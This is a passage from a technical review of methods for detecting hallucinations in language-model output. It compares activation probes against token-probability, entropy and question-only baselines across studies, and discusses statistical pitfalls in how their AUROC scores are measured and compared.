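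| Semantic entropy | 0.714 / 39% | 0.604 / 26% | 0.810 / 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.867 / 65% | 0.873 / 65% | 0.948 / 86% |
| LoRA probe | 0.905 / 72% | 0.906 / 71% | 0.983 / 95% |

In the paper's main comparison, on LongFact, the LoRA probe has an AUC of 0.90 and semantic entropy has 0.71. An ordinary linear probe accounts for about 0.15 of that 0.19 gap. The TriviaQA scores are inflated for every method because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. Token entropy still beat the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers, 0.938 to 0.918.

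Output signals probably do worse in long text because a model often has several true ways to continue. After "In 1962 she moved to", a city, a university or a new field of research could all be correct. A low token probability may then reflect the choice of what to mention rather than uncertainty about the facts. Semantic entropy has the same problem, since the ten sampled continuations can differ in meaning and all be true.

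The comparison also mixes the gain from activations with the gain from labels, because the probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled responses, while the output signals used no labels. In a further test, the researchers asked each model whether a given sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination, which gave AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models on labelled sentences to answer this question helped only marginally. This is decent evidence that labels alone don't explain the probes' advantage, though the researchers didn't train a classifier on the token probabilities.

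Label noise can lower a detector's measured AUROC. Suppose 30% of the entities are really false and the pipeline wrongly flags 15.8% of the others. About 27% of the "hallucinated" class would then be correct entities, and if these errors were random, even a perfect detector would score only 0.73 + 0.27 / 2 = 0.87. The LoRA probe scores higher than that. Either the pipeline makes fewer mistakes on real answers than on the test passages, or the probe has partly learned which entities are hard for the pipeline to verify. Relabelling 224 answers with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, raised the probes' AUROCs by about 0.01, so the probes have not just learned to reproduce one annotator's errors. But Opus might also label obscure true facts as false.

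Long answers are expensive to label, but short answers are a poor substitute for training probes. Probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long text than probes trained on long text, no matter how many examples they had. The probes trained on long text lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia.

### What a reader of the flagged text would see

Suppose an answer contains 40 entities, 10 of them fabricated, and the LoRA probe highlights entities at the threshold with a 10% false positive rate. The reader would see about ten highlights, seven on fabrications and three on correct details, and three fabrications would go unmarked. With semantic entropy at the same false positive rate, the reader would see about seven highlights, four of them on fabrications, and six fabrications would go unmarked.

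If a more reliable model fabricated only 2 of the 40 entities, the probe would highlight between one and two of them, along with about four correct details. Roughly three in four highlights would be false alarms. The highlighting could still be useful to an editor who checks every date anyway, but other readers might soon ignore it.

Because the probe scores each token as the model produces it, a system can also stop an answer partway through. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, replacing the answer with an abstention whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers fell from 55% of questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. They consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

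### Adapting the input instead of the weights

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) introduces another way to make information in the network easier for a probe to read. The method inserts a few trainable vectors into the input, usually before the text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Later tokens attend to these vectors, which changes the activations that the probe reads. Training adjusts the vectors and the probe together, a total of about 24,600 parameters for Qwen3-8B with five vectors.

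The method beat a plain linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.03 to 0.11 AUROC. For Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, it raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868. The exception was the smallest model on medical questions, where both probes were close to chance. But some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The plain probe did no better on TriviaQA as the model grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and its regularisation was not tuned (C = 1).

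Training is also much slower, because every step runs the whole language model. It took about 85 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on maths problems. The method doesn't solve the transfer problem either. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third, its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.63. They scored only whole answers, so we don't know whether the gain carries over to single claims in a long text.

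### The first token of a fabricated span

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined where output signals appear in a fabricated passage. They took document-based responses from RAGTruth, in which annotators had marked the unsupported spans, and recomputed the token probabilities of the four open models that wrote the responses. Entropy separated the first token of an unsupported span from supported tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the span was only slightly above 0.5.

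When a model invents a surname, it may spread probability over several possible first tokens, but once it has written "Mad", the ending "ero" is easy to predict. The later tokens are just as false as the first, even though the model gives them a high probability.

The first-token signal varied a lot between responses. Snel and Oh tested only output signals and suggest that hidden states might strengthen the effect. Because the vector at a later token can draw on everything before it, a probe might instead keep its signal through the whole span. "Born in 2002" shows that the informative token need not be the first. Taking the maximum over the span allows for both cases.

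### How the unit changes the AUROC

The first-token finding affects token-level scores because AUROC is an average over the positive cases. If a seven-token span has an AUROC of 0.80 on the first token and 0.52 on each of the others, its average is (0.80 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56. A detector with a token-level AUROC close to chance could therefore still be quite good at detecting the start of a fabrication.

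Scoring every token can also inflate a detector's AUROC, because most tokens are ordinary words such as "the" and "was", which a probe easily scores low. Suppose these words make up 85% of the correct tokens, and tokens inside entities make up the other 15%. If a fabricated token outranks 98% of the ordinary words but only 90% of the correct entity tokens, the token-level AUROC is 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.97, while the AUROC on entity tokens alone is 0.90. Obeso and colleagues avoid this by comparing entities only with other entities.

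If a system flags an answer whenever any of its entities passes the threshold, even a low error rate per entity adds up. With a 10% false positive rate per entity, the system would flag 98% of entirely correct answers with 40 entities, assuming independence. To flag only 10% of those answers, the rate per entity must fall to about 0.26%. Under the normal model, the LoRA probe would then catch 17% of fabricated entities. It would flag 86% of 40-entity answers with ten fabrications but only 25% of those with one. The answer-level AUROC therefore depends heavily on how many fabrications a bad answer contains, so it can't be inferred from an entity-level AUROC of 0.90 alone.

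### Claims from one text are not independent

Errors in a text tend to cluster. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that a word has a 90.2% chance of being unsupported if the word before it is unsupported, and a 0.6% chance otherwise. A detector can exploit this by using the neighbouring words. The recurrent network described earlier does this and had an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for a logistic regression that scored each word separately.

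The same dependence makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. With these two probabilities, about 18 successive words give as much information about the overall share of unsupported words as one independently drawn word. Claims are further apart, but they depend on each other too. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) points out that whether a sentence is factual depends on the sentences before it. If a biography starts by describing the wrong person, most of what follows will be wrong as well.

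If each text has m claims and results within a text have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an estimate grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 40 claims and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 4.9, so 40,000 claims from 1,000 texts give about the same precision as 8,200 independent claims. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole texts, as Wang did with company filings. The probes' lead over output signals on long text is far too large for this correction to change the conclusion, but the correction could matter for differences of 0.01 or 0.02.

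Obeso and colleagues split their data by prompt, so no text appears in both the training and test sets. However, many of their prompts come in groups of 20 on one narrow topic, so a topic could still appear in both. The HealthBench results suggest that this did little harm, since the probes do equally well on HealthBench's separate prompts.

A pooled AUROC can also hide how well a detector ranks details within one text, which is the ranking a reader of that text needs. Snel and Oh report AUROCs within responses as well as across them, and the probe studies would be more useful if they did the same.

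### Claim-level probes and joined signals

Scoring whole claims can catch false relations between real entities, but another model usually has to extract the claims after the text is finished. In *Simple factuality probes detect hallucinations in long-form natural language generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on claims, using open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. They report that the probes performed comparably to methods that sample many responses and used far less computation.

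A linear probe avoids the extra tokens that semantic entropy requires. The version of semantic entropy that Obeso and colleagues used samples ten continuations for every entity, each up to twice the entity's length. That adds up to 100 tokens for a typical five-token entity, or up to 4,000 for a text with 40 of them, and another model then has to compare the continuations.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) combines internal signals with output confidence, which neither Obeso and colleagues nor Mrykhin and Malykh do. Its detector is a small transformer that processes, for each token, the attention that the token pays to the few tokens before it in every head and layer, and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. It averages its results over the tokens of a claim. On biographies by Mistral-7B, where 29% of claims were false, it had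 a PR-AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.42 for mean token entropy and 0.54 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on hidden states.

In a separate comparison on validation data, the same architecture had a PR-AUC of 0.642 with attention and token probabilities, 0.582 with hidden states alone and 0.589 with all three. Adding hidden states made the detector worse. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because hidden states carry so much information about the topic. They did not test attention alone in this comparison, so the contribution of the token probabilities is unknown.

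For the probes on Llama-3.3-70B, the formula for correlated scores gives a rough estimate of how much adding token entropy could help. On LongFact, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.867 and token entropy has an AUROC of 0.712. Combining them would give about 0.89 if their scores were uncorrelated within each class, and no improvement over the probe alone if the correlation were 0.5. Unless the correlation is negative, adding entropy to the linear probe would help less than the LoRA adapters did.

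## When output confidence matches or beats the probe

The probes of Obeso and colleagues beat token probabilities by a wide margin on long answers, but token probabilities sometimes beat probes on short ones. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found that plain token confidence detects wrong answers better than a probe in all but the smallest models they tested.

### Seven models on trivia questions

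The study tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 TriviaQA questions. Six are base models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which are old and weak by current standards, and the seventh is Qwen2.5-7B. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly, apart from case, punctuation and articles.

The probe is a logistic regression on a single residual-stream vector, taken at the last token of the prompt or at one of the next four positions. Principal component analysis first reduces the vector to between 97 and 184 dimensions. The confidence score is the length-normalised product of the answer's token probabilities and requires no training. The table gives the AUROCs, with the probe's best layer and position in the third column.

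| Model | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, best position | Token confidence | Confidence minus best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 | −0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.025 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.101 |
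| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.081 |

Output confidence scores higher than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Elsewhere, the paper counts six models above 410 million parameters and gives leads of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen, the two biggest models, but its detailed results don't support that count or leads this large. The 0.157 is the gap between confidence and the probe's score at the last position tested, 0.604, not its best score.

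With 500 answers, the standard error of a difference is at most about 0.03 for the two largest models, so their leads are fairly clear. The other three leads could be sampling error.

### Whether the probe had a fair chance

The confidence score outperformed the probe even though two choices favoured the probe. The probe was trained on graded answers, while the confidence score used none, and Roy and colleagues report the probe's best result over several layers and positions.

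Other design choices weakened the probes. Each was trained on only 400 answers, and for Qwen only about 140 of those were wrong. Each probe also read only one token near the start of the answer, while the confidence score covered every token. In Wang's finance study, averaging the vectors over the whole answer gave a ROC-AUC 0.06 to 0.10 higher than reading the last prompt token. A gain of that size would raise Qwen's end-of-prompt probe to at most 0.73, still below the confidence score.

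The probe also looks weak next to others on the same dataset. Phillips and colleagues read the same token in four newer models, with 700 training answers, and their probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.89. Bhatnagar and colleagues used the same model as here, Qwen2.5-7B, and reached 0.873 from the question alone, compared with 0.630 here. The three studies graded answers differently, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but grading alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.24. The type of classifier is probably not the cause, since a small neural network raised AUROC by only about 0.01.

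The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe trained on a few hundred answers can perform worse than output confidence, which requires no training, but only weak evidence that probes in general perform worse on trivia.

Roy and colleagues recommend combining the two scores but did not try it. By the formula for correlated scores, the combination would reach a ROC-AUC of about 0.79 for either of the two largest models if the scores were uncorrelated within each class, and about 0.76 if the correlation were 0.5. Adding the probe to output confidence would help a little in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

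### Code models compared within a problem

Programs suit this kind of test better than trivia answers because unit tests replace the answer key. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) sampled several programs for each problem in MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. They compared only programs written for the same problem, so neither detector could benefit from differences in difficulty between problems.

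Their probe is the difference between the average vectors of passing and failing programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it had an AUROC of 0.677 on 448 programs from 56 problems, compared with 0.703 for the program's log-probability. DiffuCoder is a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked sequence over several steps instead of writing from left to right. For this model, the probe scored 0.842 and token entropy scored 0.838.

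The DiffuCoder comparison is close to a tie. It uses 19 problems with five programs each, so each problem gives at most six pairs of a passing and a failing program. Reordering one pair would change the average by about 0.01, which is more than the gap between the detectors. Miglani and colleagues also chose the probe's layer using its scores on these same programs, which favours the probe.

The probe responds to more than coding style. It separated passing from failing programs with an AUROC of 0.670 when they differed only by small edits, such as < changed to <=. But the paper gives no confidence score for those edited programs, so we don't know whether token probabilities would have done as well.

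### What hidden states add to length and token confidence

A trained baseline can include more than token probabilities. Kirin tested how much hidden states add to a classifier that already uses answer length and token confidence. The test used a looped model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The classifiers processed the text up to the line that states the final answer.

On grade-school maths, the length features had an AUROC of 0.687 and the confidence features only 0.569. Together they reached 0.731, and adding hidden states raised this to 0.797. Length probably did so well because answers were limited to 224 new tokens. About 61% of answers counted as correct under that limit, but when Kirin doubled it on other problems, 94% of the gradable answers were correct. Many of the original "errors" were just unfinished answers, so these AUROCs partly measure how well the features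 detect unfinished answers rather than confabulation.

On 680 logic puzzles, adding hidden states to the baseline raised AUROC from 0.652 to 0.763. On 599 new puzzles the gain was 0.095, but it fell to 0.032 (interval −0.031 to 0.098) when the baseline also included proof and prompt length. Including those lengths hardly reduced the gain on the original 680. It is therefore uncertain how much hidden states add to a good baseline, even for one model on one kind of puzzle.

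Agreement between samples is a harder baseline to beat. Kirin gave a classifier facts about the question and the length, confidence and agreement of four finished answers, then added the score of a probe that reads only the start of the reasoning. On the logic puzzles, adding the score changed the area under the risk-coverage curve by −0.0004 (interval −0.0014 to 0.0005). The probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 among answers that all the other gradable samples agreed with, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so the probe could add little.

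### Sixteen detectors under one protocol

Li and colleagues ran all their detectors on the same answers with the same labels, so their comparison avoids many of the differences between separate studies. Their benchmark, *OpenHalDet*, covers 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, maths, code and tool use. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Text-only detectors, average | Probability-based detectors, average | Internal detectors, average | Best output-only detector | Best internal detector |
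|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.691 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.706 | 0.757 |

On average, internal detectors score about the same as output-only detectors, but the best internal detector beats the best output-only one by 0.04 to 0.06 ROC-AUC. Labels explain much of this discrepancy. The best internal detector is always a small neural network trained on 60% of each dataset's graded answers, while none of the output-only detectors is trained. EigenScore, an untrained internal detector, did worse on average than perplexity for all four models. So did CCS, which uses labels only to decide which end of its scale means high risk.

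The lead of 0.04 to 0.06 thus combines the gain from labels with the gain from activations. Li and colleagues didn't train a combination of output signals. In Wang's study, such a combination beat the best single signal by 0.01 to 0.07 on FinQA, and a gain of that size would remove between a small part of the lead and all of it.

Some of the output-only detectors may also be weaker than they need to be. The benchmark's version of semantic entropy weights five samples by their sequence likelihoods. Long solutions can easily differ by 10 in log-likelihood, which gives the most likely sample over 99.9% of the weight. The entropy is then near zero even if all five samples disagree. This may be why semantic entropy scored only 0.509 on maths for Llama-3.1-8B, while the average log-likelihood of the same samples scored 0.760.

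Another rule inflates the AUROC of weak detectors of every kind. Li and colleagues use the test set to decide whether a high or a low score means risk, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. On HumanEval, a coding dataset with 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, random scores would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 under this rule if a third of the answers were wrong.

### An unreadable rating scored as 0.5

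The benchmark's stated-confidence detector prompts the model for a confidence from 0 to 1 and extracts the number from the reply. If it finds no number, it records 0.5. Because models usually state high confidence and AUROC depends on ranks, an answer with an unreadable rating ranks as riskier than nearly all the others.

Suppose the readable ratings have an AUROC of A, all of them are above 0.5, and a share u of ratings is unreadable regardless of whether the answer is right. The measured value is then

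AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − u)² · (A − 0.5).

If A is 0.70, the measured AUROC is 0.63 when a fifth of the ratings are unreadable and 0.55 when half are. The baseline then looks poor because the model formats its replies badly, and any probe compared with it looks better.

The rule can also raise the ROC-AUC. If 30% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones have unreadable ratings, the same detector scores 0.73, because a badly formatted reply is then a sign of error. Li and colleagues don't report how many ratings were unreadable, so the effect on their averages of 0.58 to 0.64 is unknown. It would be better to ask the model again, or to compute the rating from the probabilities of the possible numbers, and to report the share of unreadable ratings.

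### What a fair output-only baseline needs

A fair comparison should train the baseline and the probe on the same graded answers and use the same folds. It should also select settings for both, such as the probe's layer or the best output signal, using only the training data.

One of these choices is how to summarise token probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model, on six question sets. The minimum token probability had a higher F1 score than the length-normalised probability on the four sets with multiple-choice or short text answers, and a lower one on the two sets of maths problems. The least likely token in a worked solution may be a harmless choice of words. A baseline that uses the same summary for every task will be too weak on some of them.

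The baseline should also combine several signals. Bouchard and Chauhan put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average,

s = Σₖ wₖsₖ, with wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1,

choosing the weights that give the highest AUROC on graded answers. The scores include token probabilities, several measures of agreement with 15 resampled answers, and verdicts from the same model and another one. In five-fold cross-validation, this ensemble ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six sets.

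Combining scores does not always help. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities, the combination tuned for F1 scored 0.49, against 0.53 for the best single score. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression, which did worse than most of the single scores. A trained combination that performs worse than its components is a poor baseline, so researchers should use the training folds to choose between the combination and the best single signal.

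A test of what activations add also needs to combine them carefully with the output features. In an earlier version of the looped-model study, Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden dimensions and a handful of output features together. This left the output features with about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" detector was effectively just the probe. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the output features afterwards fixed this.

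Compute time belongs next to the AUROC because output-only baselines vary widely in how much computation they need. For 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues measured 4.5 seconds for perplexity, 4.6 seconds for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on hidden states, and over 430 seconds for most methods that draw five more samples. A probe that matches self-consistency on AUROC may therefore be the better choice, but speed is no reason to prefer one that only matches perplexity.

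A probe also needs labeled answers for training. In that timing test, which used at most 100 answers from each of four datasets, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.583 for the hidden-state classifier. With the full data for the same datasets, perplexity averaged 0.673 and the classifier 0.725. The averages from the timing test are very noisy because each test set contained only about 20 answers, but the reversal is consistent with the weak result of the probe that Roy and colleagues trained on 400 answers.

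### Reasons to use a probe that doesn't win

A probe could still be useful if it helped correct errors as well as detect them. Roy and colleagues added the probe's direction to the model's activations at six strengths and corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. Changing many answers should make a few of them right by luck, so a result of exactly zero may mean that the additions were too weak or too disruptive. Miglani and colleagues also saw no improvement when they steered DiffuCoder towards the direction of passing programs. It solved 14 of 30 tasks with steering and 15 without.

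The better reason to use a probe is that it can give a score at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The model also computes the probabilities of the first answer token at that point, and their entropy is an output signal that needs no generated text. Roy and colleagues' claim that output methods cannot give a score this early is therefore slightly too strong, and they did not compare the probe with this entropy.

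Their own early scores are also too low to be very useful. Under the normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.63 catches about 21% of wrong answers at a false positive rate of 10%. And a system can generate a short answer and score it before deciding whether to show it, which uses only a few tokens.

An early score should be more useful when the model reasons at length. Kirin tested this on 180 hard logic puzzles by starting six answers to each, keeping the two that a probe scored highest after 80 tokens, and choosing between the finished answers with the same kind of probe. This solved 45.6% of the puzzles, compared with 40.6% for finishing three answers and choosing among them, but the interval for the difference includes zero (−2.2 to 12.2 percentage points). The method with early stopping also used more tokens, averaging 868 per puzzle compared with 814 for three complete answers.

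## High scores that come from the question or the benchmark

Training a probe and its baseline on the same answers makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what the probe has learned. A probe can predict errors well by recognising a type of question that the model usually gets wrong, or, if a benchmark's right and wrong answers come from different writers, by detecting differences in their writing. In both cases the AUROC can be high even if the activation vectors hold no evidence about whether a particular answer is true.

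### Predicting errors from the question alone

Seo and colleagues measured how well the question alone predicts errors. They gave each question to Sentence-BERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into one vector, and trained a classifier on that vector to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier gets none of LLaMA's activations, probabilities or answers, and the encoder is too small to store many of the facts. But the vector represents the topic and form of the question, and the classifier learns from the labels which topics and forms LLaMA handles badly.

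On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions from 31 subject areas, this question-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.826. On five other datasets it scored between 0.667 and 0.701. A probe that scores 0.70 on one of those five may therefore be detecting nothing about LLaMA's knowledge. Similarly, the probe on a randomly initialised network in Wang's finance study scored 0.625, although that network had no knowledge to detect.

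Incomplete answer keys, such as the one that accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, partly explain the high scores. A question in another dataset, SimpleQuestions, asks for a TV action show, and the key accepts only *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. A detector that flags every question of that form scores well on the benchmark but is useless elsewhere, because many of the answers it flags are right. Questions in a third dataset, Mintaka, avoid the problem by including enough detail that only one answer fits. One asks for the director of *Goodfellas* who also attended New York University's film school.

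A detector can also score well by using only the question's subject area, or domain. In many ParaRel domains, LLaMA gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Suppose half the questions come from domains where it is right 83% of the time and half from domains where it is wrong 83% of the time. A detector that gives every question in the weak domains the same high risk score and every other question the same low one has an AUROC of (1 + 0.83 − 0.17) / 2 = 0.83, about what the encoder achieved.

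The type of question matters too, since guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no open ones. On Mintaka, LLaMA correctly answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions but only 40% of those with numeric answers.

Seo and colleagues call all of this "benchmark hacking". The term is fair for the incomplete answer keys but too harsh for domain and question type, which are real differences in difficulty that a deployed detector can use. But such a detector treats all questions in a category alike. If a model is poor at history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln, the detector will flag its answers about Lincoln along with the rest. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of detectors for small models that run on personal devices, warns that a single AUROC can hide this kind of uneven abstention between question categories.

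### Familiar and unseen domains

To weaken the shortcuts, Seo and colleagues trained on 15 of ParaRel's domains and tested on the other 16. For Mintaka, they removed the yes-or-no and numerical questions and also tested on unseen domains. The probe is a small neural network that takes as input LLaMA's activation vector where the answer begins. The confidence score averages the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, and the combined detector appends that score to the vector. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

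| Detector | ParaRel, familiar domains | ParaRel, unseen domains | Mintaka, original | Mintaka, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only encoder | 0.826 | 0.576 | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| Confidence | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.649 | 0.692 |
| Confidence, one-word prompt | 0.692 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.755 |
| Probe | 0.888 | 0.703 | 0.771 | 0.728 |
| Probe and confidence | 0.888 | 0.731 | 0.791 | 0.708 |
| Probe and one-word confidence | 0.890 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.749 |

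Adding confidence to the probe doesn't improve ROC-AUC in ParaRel's familiar domains. In unseen domains it raises ROC-AUC by 0.03, or by 0.06 if the prompt tells the model to answer in one word. The one-word instruction helps because the first token of an ordinary answer is often uninformative. When Seo and colleagues asked LLaMA to explain *Breaking Dawn*, it began by repeating the title, which takes no knowledge. With the instruction, its most likely first token was "Tw", the start of *Twilight*, the series the book belongs to. Across 2,152 such questions, the instruction reduced the share of answers whose first token repeated the subject from 84.5% to 12.1%. If the user needs a longer answer, getting this signal requires a second pass over the prompt.

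On the restricted Mintaka questions, one-word confidence alone beats every other detector in the table, including the one that combines it with the probe. The same happened with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA on ParaRel's unseen domains, where one-word confidence scored 0.745 alone and 0.708 with the probe. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that activations lost most of their value when they moved their detector to another question-answering dataset. A good output signal may be the safer choice for a detector that will face new subjects, and adding a probe can make detection worse.

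Losing a shortcut explains only part of the drop from 0.888 to 0.703 on ParaRel. Even a probe that had learned something real about LLaMA's knowledge might transfer badly, because the relevant pattern in the vectors may differ between domains. The score for ordinary confidence also fell, from 0.710 to 0.595, although training determines almost nothing about it except how many tokens to average. The unseen domains may be harder for all these detectors, or the earlier confidence score may also have benefited from differences between domains. The experiment also does not correct the incomplete answer keys.

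### Subtracting one AUROC from another

Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a probe's score reflects the model's knowledge of itself by subtracting the score of the question-only encoder:

model's share ≈ AUROC(probe) − AUROC(question only).

On ParaRel, this gives 0.888 − 0.826 = 0.06 in familiar domains and 0.703 − 0.576 = 0.13 in unseen ones. They conclude that the probe uses the model's self-knowledge more once the shortcuts are gone.

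But the subtraction works only if the contributions of the question and the model add up, and AUROCs don't add up, since they can't exceed 1. By the earlier formula for two combined scores, it is the squared distances between the class means that add when the scores are uncorrelated within each class:

d² = d_question² + d_model².

The same evidence raises the AUROC less when the baseline detector is better. A source with a distance of 1 has an AUROC of 0.76 by itself. Adding it raises the AUROC by 0.26 for a useless detector, by 0.06 for a detector that already scores 0.80, and by 0.03 for one at 0.90.

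Working backwards with this formula gives a smaller estimate of the model's own evidence in unseen domains than in familiar ones, whereas subtracting the AUROCs gives one about twice as large. In familiar domains, the probe has a distance of 1.72 and the encoder 1.33, which leaves √(1.72² − 1.33²) = 1.09 for the model's own evidence, or an AUROC of 0.78. In unseen domains, the distances are 0.76 and 0.27, which leaves 0.71, or an AUROC of 0.69.

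Neither pair of figures is a trustworthy measurement. The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, and both methods assume that the encoder captures everything about the question that LLaMA's vectors contain. A small encoder may not capture which names are obscure, and a probe that detects this property of the question would then appear to detect self-knowledge. The subtraction only measures how much AUROC a user of this dataset gains by replacing the encoder with the probe.

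### Stronger question baselines on ConfabQA

Many question sets mix well-known older facts with events that happened after the model's training data ended, so a probe can predict errors by detecting a recent year. Kazei's study uses ConfabQA, a benchmark of 784 questions published in November 2026. To remove the recent-year cue, ConfabQA includes 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards (Rod Steiger).

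Kazei compares each probe with the strongest of four classifiers that use no activations. The first uses the words of the question, and the second uses numerical features of the text. The third adds the domain, and the fourth also adds the category the question was written for (well known, obscure, or after the cutoff). The comparison is strict because that category amounts to a difficulty rating, which no deployed detector would have.

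The probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline over all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on those about events before the cutoff, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions. Accuracy varied by 3 to 6 points between folds, and choosing the best of 29 layers slightly favors the probe. Repeating the comparison on balanced subsamples supported the overall gain but not the gains within the smaller groups. For this model and these questions, the hidden state therefore adds little information about correctness beyond what the question provides.

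Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on other questions. On balanced samples from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, its probe beat the strongest question baseline by 21 to 25 points. Qwen3-1.7B's probe gained only 4.4 points on the same PopQA questions. If the question baseline were right 60% of the time on a balanced set, its AUROC under the normal model would be 0.64. A gain of 4.4 points would raise that to 0.70, and a gain of 25 points to 0.93.

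Model size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model but gained only 5.8 points. Refusals explain little of it. A correctness probe can score higher by recognising refusals, which count as not correct, but about 83% of Llama's margin remained when Kazei left them out of the evaluation. Llama's probe also transferred unusually well between ConfabQA, PopQA and TriviaQA. Without retraining, it kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common class, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B lost most of theirs.

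Kazei suggests that training is responsible. Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible but untested, and separating the effect of training from other differences between the models would take more than three model families. Even Llama's margin fell to a few points on ConfabQA when the baseline included the difficulty category. A small or large margin on one model and dataset is therefore weak evidence about probes in general.

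### Refusals are easier to predict than errors

In Kazei's tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the probe with the largest lead over the question baselines read the last layer and separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.944. Its accuracy was 7.4 points above the best question baseline. On questions about events after the cutoff, where all 147 refusals occurred, the lead was 9.6 points.

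The probe predicts refusals much better than correctness because a refusal is something the model is about to write. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei converted the probe's direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The probe mostly detects which opening the model is about to use. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world outside the model, and the model's vectors may not represent it.

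Kazei looked for a similar marker of confabulation among 32,768 features from a sparse autoencoder and found none. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing. The search covered one layer and one set of features, which reconstructs only about half of the variation in the vectors, so a marker could still exist elsewhere.

The refusal probe could help a system predict whether the model will decline to answer. It isn't evidence that probes detect confabulations with an AUROC of 0.94, because neither class in this test contains correct answers, and a reader can already see a refusal in the text.

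### Answers the model did not write

If every question appears twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, no score based on the question alone can beat chance. Several benchmarks are built this way, and researchers run the model over the supplied answers instead of having it write its own. Probe scores on these benchmarks are sometimes close to perfect.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. HaluEval-QA provides a background passage, a question, and a right or wrong answer. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe reads the vector at the last token of the supplied answer. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

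| Dataset | Linear probe | EigenScore | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.465–0.522 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.478–0.541 |

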